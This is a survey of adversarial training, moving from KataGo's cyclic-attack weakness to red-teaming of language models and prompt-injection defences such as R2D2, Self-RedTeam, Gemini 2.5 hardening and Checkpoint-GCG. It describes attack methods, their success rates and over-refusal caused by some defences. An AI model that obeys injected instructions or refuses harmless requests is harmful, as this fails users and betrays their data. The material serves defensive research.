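Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits. With ten million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary, by contrast, loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

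Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. A version trained with about half as much computing already won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Early and late checkpoints had partly different weaknesses, so the adversary had to change its strategy as it moved to later checkpoints. But the final attack also worked well on the checkpoint from a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, which suggests that the cyclic weakness, or a very similar one, persisted through most of training.

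### KataGo's first retraining

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, explains that some of these positions came from games against the adversary and others from online players who had found them. KataGo played against itself from each position and learned from the result, so nobody had to supply the correct moves. The share of such games later grew to a few tenths of a percent.

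By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits, and 119 of 2,050 at 11 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against retrained versions of KataGo. The adversary went on to win 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits, still using a cyclic attack. Wang and colleagues note that each gain in win rate took more computing than it had against the original KataGo. Retraining therefore made KataGo harder to beat, but by much less than its results against the original adversary suggested.

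### Three defences and new attacks

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They compared how much computing was used to train each adversary and its target. An attacker can always win about half of its games by training an equally strong program, so an attack reveals a weakness mainly when training the adversary takes much less computing than training such a program. They also asked whether a human could have avoided the mistakes the adversary exploited.

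The table shows their main results. "Extra training" is the training each adversary needed beyond that of the older adversary it started from. The last column also includes that earlier training.

| Program attacked | New adversary | Win rate (target's visits per move) | Extra training (GPU-days) | Total computing, relative to the target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 1,098 | 13% |
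| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% (512) | 1,697 | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 293 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from round nine | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 1,005 | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Trained from an early adversary | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 1,237 | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Trained from the original cyclic adversary | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) | 211 | 9% |
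| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% (65,536) | 409 | 467% |

The December 2023 version of KataGo had trained on cyclic positions for a year and no longer lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues beat it with another cyclic attack and with the gift attack, which makes KataGo give away two stones for no good reason. KataGo then needs to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it, and one of the adversary's captured groups comes back to life. KataGo's developer found that older networks also misjudged such positions, so the weakness probably existed before the retraining.

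In February 2024 the developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's from 65% to 3% at 4,096. But a new cyclic adversary, which made KataGo form a larger and more oblong ring, won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

This new attack took 293 GPU-days of extra training, about a quarter as much as the previous cyclic one. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's own training between the two versions took about 8,000 GPU-days, nearly all of it on ordinary games. They suspect that the earlier adversary learned slowly because it had to train against more than a dozen successive KataGo releases and happened to settle on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. They don't think the newer version of KataGo was easier to attack.

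Tseng and colleagues next ran nine rounds of attack and retraining, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the retrained KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

With 256 visits, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it had just trained on, and it kept beating all the earlier ones. Its training data still included games from every previous round, which probably prevented the forgetting that affects plain self-play.

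But the ninth adversary, which KataGo had not trained against, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained two more adversaries directly against the final KataGo, without access to the versions from earlier rounds. One started from an early checkpoint of the original adversary, before it had learned the cyclic attack, and still learned a cyclic attack. Both new adversaries beat the final KataGo easily at 512 visits but won only 4% to 5% of games at 4,096. Testing with only these two would have made KataGo seem fairly robust with enough search, despite its losses to the ninth adversary.

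The attacks took 5,114 GPU-days over the nine rounds, while retraining KataGo took only 282. Defending against a known adversary therefore takes much less compute than finding the next one. The retraining also seems to have made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play, as the 2022 version won 66% of games against the final one when both used 4,096 visits.

At first, the researchers used checkpoints from each round of retraining as easier opponents for the next adversary. They later found that the final KataGo with very little search was weak enough for an adversary to learn from, and estimated that skipping the checkpoint in round four would have saved 420 of the attack's 1,195 GPU-days. But these adversaries started from earlier successful ones, so they needed easy opponents less than an adversary starting from random parameters would.

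In games between all these versions, an adversary that beat a newer version of KataGo usually beat the older ones too, but retraining had largely stopped older attacks from working on newer versions. Once a developer has trained on a collection of old failures, it can therefore become a poor guide to new ones.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They did not train it on cyclic attacks, so the experiment tested whether the convolutional network caused the weakness, not whether retraining could fix it.

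The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer-based program at 512 visits. After further training, an adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, again with a cyclic attack. This adversary had used more computing than its target, but a human expert could also carry out the attack. The weakness is therefore not specific to convolutional networks. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a hybrid of the two designs, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust on cyclic positions but still vulnerable.

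### Why the repairs did not last

The retraining may have been too small or too narrow. KataGo's training used about 8,000 GPU-days between December 2023 and May 2024. If cyclic positions accounted for 0.3% of that, they used about 24 GPU-days, far less than the 293 that the next attack needed. The nine-round experiment used a much larger share of adversarial games, but its retraining used in total only 1.3% as much computing as the original KataGo's training. It also covered only nine adversaries, each trained from the one before.

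Some results suggest that more retraining would help. One cyclic adversary always made nearly the same shape inside the ring, which Tseng and colleagues take as a sign that retraining had left fewer ways to attack. The two adversaries trained separately against the final KataGo also stopped improving at high levels of search, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the 2022 version at those levels. Outside Go, *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training an attacker and a defender against each other at large scale made language models more robust on held-out tests.

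The other explanation is that retraining repairs particular forms of the attack without correcting what the network gets wrong about rings. The cyclic attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. A human sees them all as the same trick, and an amateur can usually defend by capturing the inner group first. KataGo learned to handle the forms it had trained on but was still vulnerable to new ones.

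A comment by KataGo's author on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives evidence that the ring itself causes the mistake. In many of the positions KataGo misjudges, editing the board to break the ring removes the error, even when the other important features stay the same.

Evidence from the network's internal activity is more mixed. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. The activity differed strongly in a few places at the network's 26th layer. Retraining on cyclic positions had changed the activity in those places in much the same way as breaking the ring did. So the retraining seems to have affected how the network processes rings, rather than just teaching it the right answer for certain positions. But the later attacks show that this change did not cover every kind of ring.

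Training on hand-made positions may work well for repairing a weakness that always takes much the same form. KataGo had earlier trained on such positions to fix its play in a complicated opening sequence. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website for the research, notes that this weakness seemed to return in the vision transformer, which had trained without them. This observation comes from one game against a professional, and nobody reports searching for new ways to exploit the repaired opening.

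The results fit the second explanation better at the scale tested so far. If each repair had fixed a substantial part of the underlying weakness, new cyclic attacks should have taken steadily more compute to train, but the attacks on KataGo's successive versions show no such trend. However, three attacks, each trained somewhat differently, are too few to establish a trend, and they don't show what far more retraining would do. Tseng and colleagues also did not test the larger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024.

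Tseng and colleagues suggest finding ways to generate varied attacks with less compute, or training methods that generalise better from a few attacks. They also suspect that self-play contributes to the weakness, because a program that only plays an opponent like itself may never explore the positions that expose it. Training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did, might lead the program to such positions, but they did not try this with KataGo.

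## From 2022: Collecting failures from successive versions of a language model

Developers of language models also attack their own models and retrain them on the attacks, as happened with KataGo. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, describes this as common practice in industry and research. In each round, the developers collect prompts that make the current version fail and pair them with the responses they want, often refusals. They train the next version on these pairs, sometimes together with the failures of earlier versions.

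*GPT-Red* explains that supervised training needs a full example of the right response to a malicious prompt, whereas reinforcement learning starts from the prompt alone and rewards the model for responding safely.

Successive versions are separated by a whole round of training, and sometimes by a new base model, whereas checkpoints from a single fine-tuning run can be much closer together. Each version has also trained on its predecessor's failures. If the training works, those failures are among the inputs the new version is least likely to fail on, so testing it on them won't reveal what is still wrong. They are still useful as training data that may keep the model from forgetting earlier fixes.

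### Human attackers against a story filter

An early example comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model add one sentence to three-sentence story excerpts. They trained a second model, a classifier, to reject any continuation in which a character got hurt. They wanted to eliminate failures in which the classifier accepted a continuation containing an injury.

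The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled excerpts from fan fiction, then collected attacks in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier scored as safe, which gave 1,492 training examples. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these, and the researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier also scored as safe. In the third, contractors produced 4,904 examples with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

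Human labellers checked all of these and judged many harmless, including 79% of the paraphrases. The training data therefore also included texts that resembled attacks but that the classifier should accept.

After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They removed ordinary excerpts at random to keep the training set the same size, so the later classifiers did not benefit from more data. Contractors then attacked the classifiers again, without knowing which one they were working on.

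| | First classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a new failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a new failure, without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless continuations rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The longer search times were measured on new attacks, so the classifier had improved on more than the examples it was shown. But the contractors used the same methods as in the training rounds and still needed less than an hour per failure. The failures they found later tended to be borderline cases, such as a death that the text only implied. The researchers also attacked the classifiers, using other tricks, and found injuries that were more blatant.

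The ordinary failure rate did not measurably change, but the test could not have detected a halving. The 100,033 labelled continuations included 2,447 injuries, and none of the four classifiers missed more than three of them. If a classifier misses two, its true failure rate could be anywhere from about an eighth of the measured rate to three and a half times it. The result therefore doesn't show that training on attacks leaves ordinary failures unaffected.

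Attacks written against the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, while the final classifier resisted attacks written against its predecessors. The Go adversaries showed a similar pattern. Most of the remaining failures had therefore been there from the beginning, but the examples collected in earlier rounds did not cover them.

All four classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations because the researchers had set a very strict threshold. A story generator can write another sentence when one is rejected, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be of little use. Refusing harmless requests, or over-refusal, is therefore a more serious problem when a developer trains the chatbot itself.

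### A pool of prompts that changes with the model

Automatic attacks can also be slow. GCG uses a model's gradients to adjust a piece of text until the model is likely to begin its answer by complying. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, report that GCG takes 20 minutes per prompt on a model with seven billion parameters. Their training method, R2D2, saves much of this time by carrying each attack forward as the model trains, much as ATTA does with images.

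R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each of 500 training steps, it draws eight at random, improves each with five steps of GCG against the current model, and trains the model on the results. On average, about 22 training steps pass between updates to a given prompt, so each update starts from an attack optimized against a slightly older model. Every 50 steps, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

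The training uses two losses for each attack prompt x:

$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\big) \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(r\mid x)$$

Here f is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, t is the compliant opening the attack is meant to produce, and r is a fixed refusal. The first loss is 2.3 if the model gives the compliant opening a probability of 0.9, and falls to 0.1 if training lowers that probability to 0.1. The second loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, is meant to keep the model useful.

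The whole run took 16 hours on eight graphics processors, or 128 processor-hours. Running GCG from scratch for each of the 4,000 updates would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours.

When Mazeika and colleagues attacked the finished model with GCG, 5.9% of attempts succeeded. The next lowest rates were 31.8% and 30.2%, for two versions of Llama 2. R2D2 improved robustness against every attack tested, but it helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which another language model rewrites the request in ordinary prose. Averaged over all the attacks, both versions of Llama 2 were more robust than the R2D2 model. Much of the gain was therefore specific to the kind of attack used in training.

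The model trained with R2D2 had a reported score of 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversation, compared with 6.5 for another model built on the same base. The models also differed in other ways, so R2D2 may not account for the whole gap. MT-Bench isn't designed to detect over-refusal, and neither is the attack success rate, since a model that refused every request would get a perfect rate of zero. These figures therefore don't measure how R2D2 affects refusals of harmless requests.

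### Attackers trained against a periodically retrained victim

Developers can also train a language model to write attacks by rewarding it whenever the victim (the model under attack) gives a harmful response. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found in *Active Attacks* that such attackers tend to settle on one easy kind of request. Even an attacker trained with a GFlowNet, a method meant to encourage variety, mostly wrote variations on asking where someone lives.

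The training objective explains why this happens. It penalises the attacker for straying too far from natural text, and in theory the best attacker writes each prompt x with probability

$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

Here p_ref is how likely an ordinary language model is to write the prompt, and r is the average probability that the victim's response is harmful, as estimated by a second model. A smaller β makes the attacker concentrate more on the prompts with the highest reward. Suppose β is 0.1 and two equally natural kinds of prompt have rewards of 0.9 and 0.5. The first kind is then e⁴, or about 55, times as likely, so it makes up 98% of the attacks. If the developer trains the victim to refuse the first kind and that kind's reward drops to 0.05, the second kind makes up 99%.

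Yun and colleagues use this to push the attacker towards new failures. At regular intervals, they fine-tune the victim to refuse all the successful prompts collected so far. They then reset the attacker to its starting parameters, so that it does not keep producing the same kinds of prompt, and train it against the new victim. They pool the prompts from every round. The default is five rounds, by which point variety had stopped increasing.

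The intermediate victims are used only to find more failures. To produce the final model, Yun and colleagues train an attacker to imitate the whole pool, have it write 1,024 prompts, and fine-tune the victim to refuse them. This avoids relying on a model that has been fine-tuned several times in a row.

They tried this on four victim models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The reinforcement-learning baselines had the same number of attempts against each victim and also supplied 1,024 prompts. The table gives the share of attacks that the victims resisted, averaged over the four models. The PPO attacker in the second row trained with another reinforcement-learning method, which gave it a bonus for novel prompts.

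| Source of the victim's training prompts | Attacks from the GFlowNet attacker | Attacks from Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None (original victim) | 3.5% | 11.3% |
| PPO with a novelty bonus | 60.8% | 51.5% |
| GFlowNet with a fixed victim | 97.9% | 71.9% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.8% | 99.6% |

Changing the victim through periodic retraining found more failures and added only 6% to the training time. Yun and colleagues emphasise a 400-fold improvement, but this figure divides one method's success rate against the other's victim (31.28%) by the other method's success rate against the first's victim (0.07%). A ratio with such a small denominator is not very informative. The drop in resistance from 97.9% to 71.9% in the third row is a better measure of what the fixed-victim attacker missed.

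Most of these figures come from testing the victim on new prompts from attackers that had never trained against the finished model. They show that the victim learned more than the exact wording of 1,024 prompts, but they don't measure how it would do against a newly trained attacker. Such an attacker might still find failures, because during the rounds, newly reset attackers kept finding new kinds of failure in victims that had just learned to refuse all the earlier ones.

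Prompts that made a small model fail also worked as training data for much larger models. After training on prompts found with a 1.5-billion-parameter victim, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama resisted 99.3% of attacks from the various methods, compared with 70.5% after training on the GFlowNet prompts. The test favored the first set of training prompts because it included attacks from the same source.

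Yun and colleagues measured usefulness on six standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and the fine-tuned victim did about as well as the original. None of the six tests for over-refusal, and the fine-tuning may have caused some. Their examples of successful attacks include questions about the usual treatment for tetanus and Spain's laws against assault. The judging model flagged the responses as harmful advice, and a victim trained on such prompts learns to refuse reasonable questions.

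### Self-play between attacker and defender

If an attacker is more useful when its victim keeps changing, a developer could update both continuously. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both roles and learns from each new attack as soon as it has written it.

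Half of the attacker's starting requests are harmless, to discourage the defender from refusing too often. The attacker disguises the harmful requests and makes the harmless ones look suspicious. A judging model then labels whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the defender refused. The defender gains points for harmless responses, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the opposite score, so it can gain points by provoking either a harmful response or a needless refusal.

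Liu, Jiang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simpler version of the game, in which one reward model scores each response and a plain refusal scores zero. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, every response scores at least zero, which counts as safe under the reward model. If some prompt still got a response with a negative score, the attacker would always use that prompt, and the defender would do better by refusing. Liu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that training may never reach an equilibrium. The guarantee also depends on how accurately the reward model scores safety.

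The main baseline trains the same model only as a defender, against a fixed set of attacks. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The first two columns of figures give the success rates of disguised harmful requests in two fixed test sets, WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak. The third gives the share of harmless requests the model answers when they are worded like harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The last shows how often an automatic judge preferred the model's answers to ordinary requests over GPT-4o's.

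| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.9% | 74.2% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 9.4% | 51.4% | 96.8% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and ordinary conversations | 12.2% | 50.5% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and ordinary conversations | 8.0% | 37.2% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

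Self-play produced more robust models than training on fixed attacks in both comparisons. The baseline soon resisted nearly all of its own training attacks, but this robustness carried over less well to the benchmarks. When training included ordinary conversations, both methods took about three and a half hours on an eight-billion-parameter model, so training time doesn't explain the difference in that case. Without those conversations, self-play took nearly 50% longer.

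Usefulness fell mainly because ordinary answers got worse, rather than because of over-refusal. Adding ordinary conversations restored the quality of those answers but reduced robustness somewhat. Results depended on the model. On the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Self-RedTeam reduced the preference score from 24.7% to 21.4%, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered fell from 98.4% to 93.6%. In a version of Llama whose safety training had been removed, that share fell from 99.2% to 80.6%.

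Liu, Jiang and colleagues also tested a defence called LLM-LAT, which caused much worse over-refusal. It made Llama 3.1 refuse nearly every harmful request, but the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. The defence would have looked excellent if they had measured only attack success.

They then ran new attacks on three sizes of Qwen2.5. PAIR, in which another language model revises a prompt after each failure, succeeded 22% to 31% of the time against the original models and 11% to 19% after self-play. An attack that plans over several turns of conversation still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time after self-play, down from 76% to 88%. The training had used single requests, so this again suggests that robustness carries over best to attacks similar to those in training. These tests compare the retrained models only with the originals, so they don't show whether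 self-play protects against an adaptive attacker better than training on fixed attacks does.

### Google's and OpenAI's training against prompt injection

Prompt injection makes it harder to keep a model useful, because a model that reads emails and web pages can't refuse every task in which it finds a suspicious instruction. It has to ignore the instruction and finish the user's task. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5 to do this.

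The developers created a wide range of conversations in which the model uses tools and can access private information. Automated attackers then wrote thousands of hidden instructions that made the model misuse that information. To get a correct response to each, the developers gave the model an explicit warning about private data and used a classifier to keep only the responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the attack. They trained the model on these examples and added reinforcement learning.

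They first replayed 1,799 old attack prompts with instructions optimised against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% on Gemini 2.5, even though the prompts involved tools that the adversarial training had not covered. Then they ran new attacks against each model. Two of the attack methods produce ordinary prose, while beam search produces random-looking text. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar.

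| Fresh attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP (prose) | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, actor-critic (prose) | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP (prose) | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, actor-critic (prose) | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from 89% to 42%, so the new model was more robust to fresh attacks as well. But the best attack on the calendar still worked almost every time. Google's researchers say that without the fresh attacks they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

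The table compares Gemini 2.5 with the previous Gemini, not with a version of Gemini 2.5 that had no adversarial training. The two models differ in many ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of that training. The researchers suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made the reduction smaller for attacks in prose.

A simple warning in the prompt was more effective in the calendar case, reducing TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But such a warning can also stop the model from sharing information the user wants shared. The researchers argue that the adversarial training did not make the model less useful, citing its rating of 1,392 on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers, which is on a par with other leading models. This general rating may not show whether the model has become too reluctant to act on harmless text in an email or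 document.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar cycle for an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI trained an attacker with reinforcement learning and let it test each hidden instruction in a simulator before settling on one. The simulator returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which outside attackers can't see. The attacker learned to lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed.

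OpenAI then trained the agent against this attacker, prioritizing attacks on which the current agent failed, and released the resulting checkpoint to all Atlas users. The post gives no success rates before or after training, no baseline and no measure of usefulness. It is good evidence that a major developer uses the cycle on a released product, but not of how much the training helped. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

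### Old and new failures together, or new ones alone

Old failures take up training time that a developer could spend on new ones. None of the language-model studies covered here compares a model trained on old and new failures with one trained for the same time on new failures alone. Ziegler and colleagues kept the size of the training set constant, but they trained each classifier on all the attacks collected so far. Yun and colleagues pooled the prompts from every round and did not report results for a victim model trained only on the last round's prompts.

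A direct test would give two copies of one model the same number of examples and the same amount of training. One copy would train only on the latest failures, and the other on a mixture of old and new ones. Replaying old attacks would show how much the first copy had forgotten, and new attacks would show whether including old failures had made the second more robust.

*DARWIN* (2026) comes closest. It trains a guard model, which flags unsafe text, alongside an attacker that keeps adding to its collection of strategies. The comparison matched several variants for budget and number of training samples:

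| How the guard trained | Unsafe text caught, average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of prompts from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| New prompts throughout from an attacker with 100 fixed strategies | 90.3% |
| New prompts throughout from an attacker with 200 fixed strategies | 92.5% |
| Attacker that evolves without feedback from the guard | 91.7% |
| Attacker that evolves with feedback from the guard | 95.0% |

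An evolving attacker exposes the guard to older strategies before newer ones. Without feedback, this was no better than using the 200-strategy attacker from the start. The full method's advantage therefore seems to come from targeting the current guard's weaknesses rather than from the sequence of older attacks. But every variant trained on some kind of attacker, and none mixed stored failures with new ones. The figures also don't include how much harmless text the guard wrongly flagged.

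Evidence from other kinds of model is mixed. Replaying old attacks hardly helped Wang and Ding's image classifiers. In the nine-round Go experiment, KataGo kept beating its earlier adversaries, but the researchers did not train a version without the old games for comparison.

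## From 2025: Testing a language model's defence through its fine-tuning checkpoints

In *Alignment Under Pressure*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) at Imperial College London used the closely spaced checkpoints of single fine-tuning runs to test two published defences against prompt injection. They posted the paper in May 2025 and later revised it under the title *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*. By going through the checkpoints, they broke defended models that a direct search could hardly break. In a small experiment, they also retrained one of the models on the attacks they had found.

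### Two defences by fine-tuning

Prompt injection works because the model receives one stretch of text containing both the user's request and the email or web page it has to read, and it may obey an instruction in either. Both defences train the model to obey only the user.

The first, StruQ, reserves special markers that separate the user's instructions from the data. Its developers fine-tune a model on ordinary examples and on examples with an instruction planted in the data, where the correct response ignores the planted instruction. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) explains that a filter also removes any copies of the markers from incoming text, so an attacker can't forge them.

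SecAlign, the second, gives the model two responses to each example. The good response, $y_w$, answers the user, and the bad one, $y_l$, obeys the planted instruction. The training method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Write d(x) for how strongly a model prefers the good response on input x, measured as the log-probability of the good response minus that of the bad one. DPO then minimises

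$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d_\theta(x_{\text{inj}}) - d_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{inj}})\,]\big)$$

Here $x_{\text{inj}}$ is the input with the planted instruction, θ is the model in training, and "ref" is a frozen copy of the undefended model. σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to prefer the good response more strongly than the undefended copy does.

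*SecAlign* (2024) reports that attacks using an optimisation algorithm succeeded less than a quarter as often against SecAlign as against StruQ. But *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that the published attack success rates, 4% for StruQ and 0% for SecAlign, came mainly from tests of a single planted instruction, which told the model to print a particular word.

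Yang and colleagues also found that the original test code guided the search with one prompt format and scored the results with another, which probably made the attack look weaker than it was. In their replication, direct search succeeded 6% of the time against a Llama model defended with SecAlign, compared with the published 0%, and 18% of the time against a Mistral model, compared with the published 1%.

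### Following an attack through the checkpoints

Their method, Checkpoint-GCG, uses the same gradient-based search, GCG, that Mazeika and colleagues used for training. It changes only where each search starts:

1. Attack the model as it was before the defensive fine-tuning. It has no defence yet, so the search soon finds a piece of text that makes it obey the planted instruction.
2. Use that text as the starting point for a search against an early checkpoint of the fine-tuning.
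3. Carry the result on to the next checkpoint, and continue until the search reaches the finished model.

ATTA uses the same principle when it carries image alterations from one epoch to the next. Yang and colleagues propose their method as an audit for developers to run before release, since an outside attacker would rarely have the checkpoints.

They tried it on 50 prompts, each containing a user's task and some data. The planted instruction again told the model to print a particular word, and an attack succeeded if the response began with that word. The table shows success rates against SecAlign.

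| Defended model | Direct search, usual length | Direct search, same number of steps as the checkpoint search | Search through checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance. On the Llama model, the search through checkpoints succeeded on 44 of the 50 prompts, a success rate of 88% (95% interval about 76% to 94%). Giving direct search more steps hardly helped, so the benefit came from the starting points rather than the extra steps.

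Yang and colleagues started direct searches from text that had already succeeded against the same defended model on a different prompt. This raised the success rate on the Llama model only from 6% to 16%.

The result also held with another algorithm and with other planted instructions. BEAST, a search method that uses no gradients, succeeded on 80% of 20 prompts when it searched through checkpoints and on none when it searched directly. On another 20 prompts, each with its own planted instruction, Checkpoint-GCG succeeded 80% of the time and direct search 15%. The gain was much smaller against a model fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. Direct search got past the refusals 56% of the time, and search through checkpoints did so 68% of the time.

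Related models share some of the weaknesses. Yang and colleagues optimised a single piece of text on ten prompts, and it worked on 75% of 198 other prompts. It also worked 64% of the time on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a newer Llama model with an improved version of the defence, although they had used none of that model's checkpoints. Text found using the Mistral and Qwen models never worked on Meta-SecAlign-8B.

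### Why small steps might help

Yang and colleagues offer a rough mathematical argument for why the path helps. Write f(s, θ) for the log-probability that a model with parameters θ gives the response the attacker wants when the attack text is s. A fine-tuning step moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the training loss ℓ, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η. If the step is small, then

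$$f(s,\theta_{i+1}) \approx f(s,\theta_i) - \eta\,\nabla_\theta f(s,\theta_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_i)$$

The training penalises the model for obeying planted instructions, so the last term usually makes the old attack text less effective, but one small step reduces its effectiveness only slightly. If the best attack text also changes only slightly, the old text is still close to it, and a short search can recover the lost effectiveness.

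In an invented example, moving to the next checkpoint always lowers the log-probability by 0.5, and the search always raises it back to −0.1, a probability of 90%. Each new search therefore starts from −0.6, a probability of 55%. Without these searches, 40 checkpoints would lower the log-probability to about −20, or two chances in a billion, and the text that beat the undefended model would be of little use as a starting point against the finished model.

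The argument's weak point is its assumption that the best attack text changes smoothly. Text consists of separate words and symbols, so the best choice can stay the same for a while and then jump to something very different. Yang and colleagues describe the argument as only a heuristic.

Their measurements fit it fairly well, though. In the attack they trace in detail, the probability of success often fell at a new checkpoint and recovered after a few search steps. Most of the searching was on checkpoints from fairly early in the fine-tuning, when the parameters were changing fastest. When they used only a handful of checkpoints, with larger gaps between them, the success rate on 20 prompts dropped from 100% to 20%.

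They also gave the finished model the attack texts from each intermediate checkpoint. Early in the path, each new text drew more of the finished model's attention away from the user's request and towards the planted instruction, even though the search had not yet reached that model. This is fairly direct evidence that the weaknesses of early checkpoints overlap with those of the final one. Intermediate models made by blending the undefended and defended parameters in gradually changing proportions worked about as well as the real checkpoints (90% on 20 prompts), so a gradual path may matter more than the training history.

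### Retraining on the attacks

Yang and colleagues then used the attacks as training data, as large laboratories do with the failures of earlier versions. They used DPO to fine-tune the defended Llama model further on 30 of the 50 prompts, with the attack texts from the search through checkpoints. For comparison, they trained a second model on examples with only the planted instruction, and a third on examples with text from direct search.

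Yang and colleagues attacked each retrained model on the 20 held-out prompts. For each prompt, the search started from the text that had succeeded against the original model and went through the new checkpoints from the retraining. The intervals below use the Wilson method, which they use for their other results.

| Added to the model's training | Successful attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
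| Nothing (original defended model) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 84–100% |
| The planted instruction alone | 19 of 20 (95%) | 76–99% |
| The instruction with text from direct search | 17 of 20 (85%) | 64–95% |
| The instruction with text found through checkpoints | 10 of 20 (50%) | 30–70% |

The last two results probably differ by more than chance. If the two sets of 20 attacks are treated as independent samples, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. But the difference could be anywhere from about 6 to 57 percentage points. Yang and colleagues also report only one retrained model for each kind of data, so it is unclear how much the result would vary if they repeated the training.

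The test is stronger because the prompts were new to the retrained models and the researchers ran a new search instead of replaying old attacks. However, every search started from the kind of text that the last model had just trained against. A search that started from the undefended model might have found different attacks and succeeded more often, so the last model may be more vulnerable than the 50% figure suggests.

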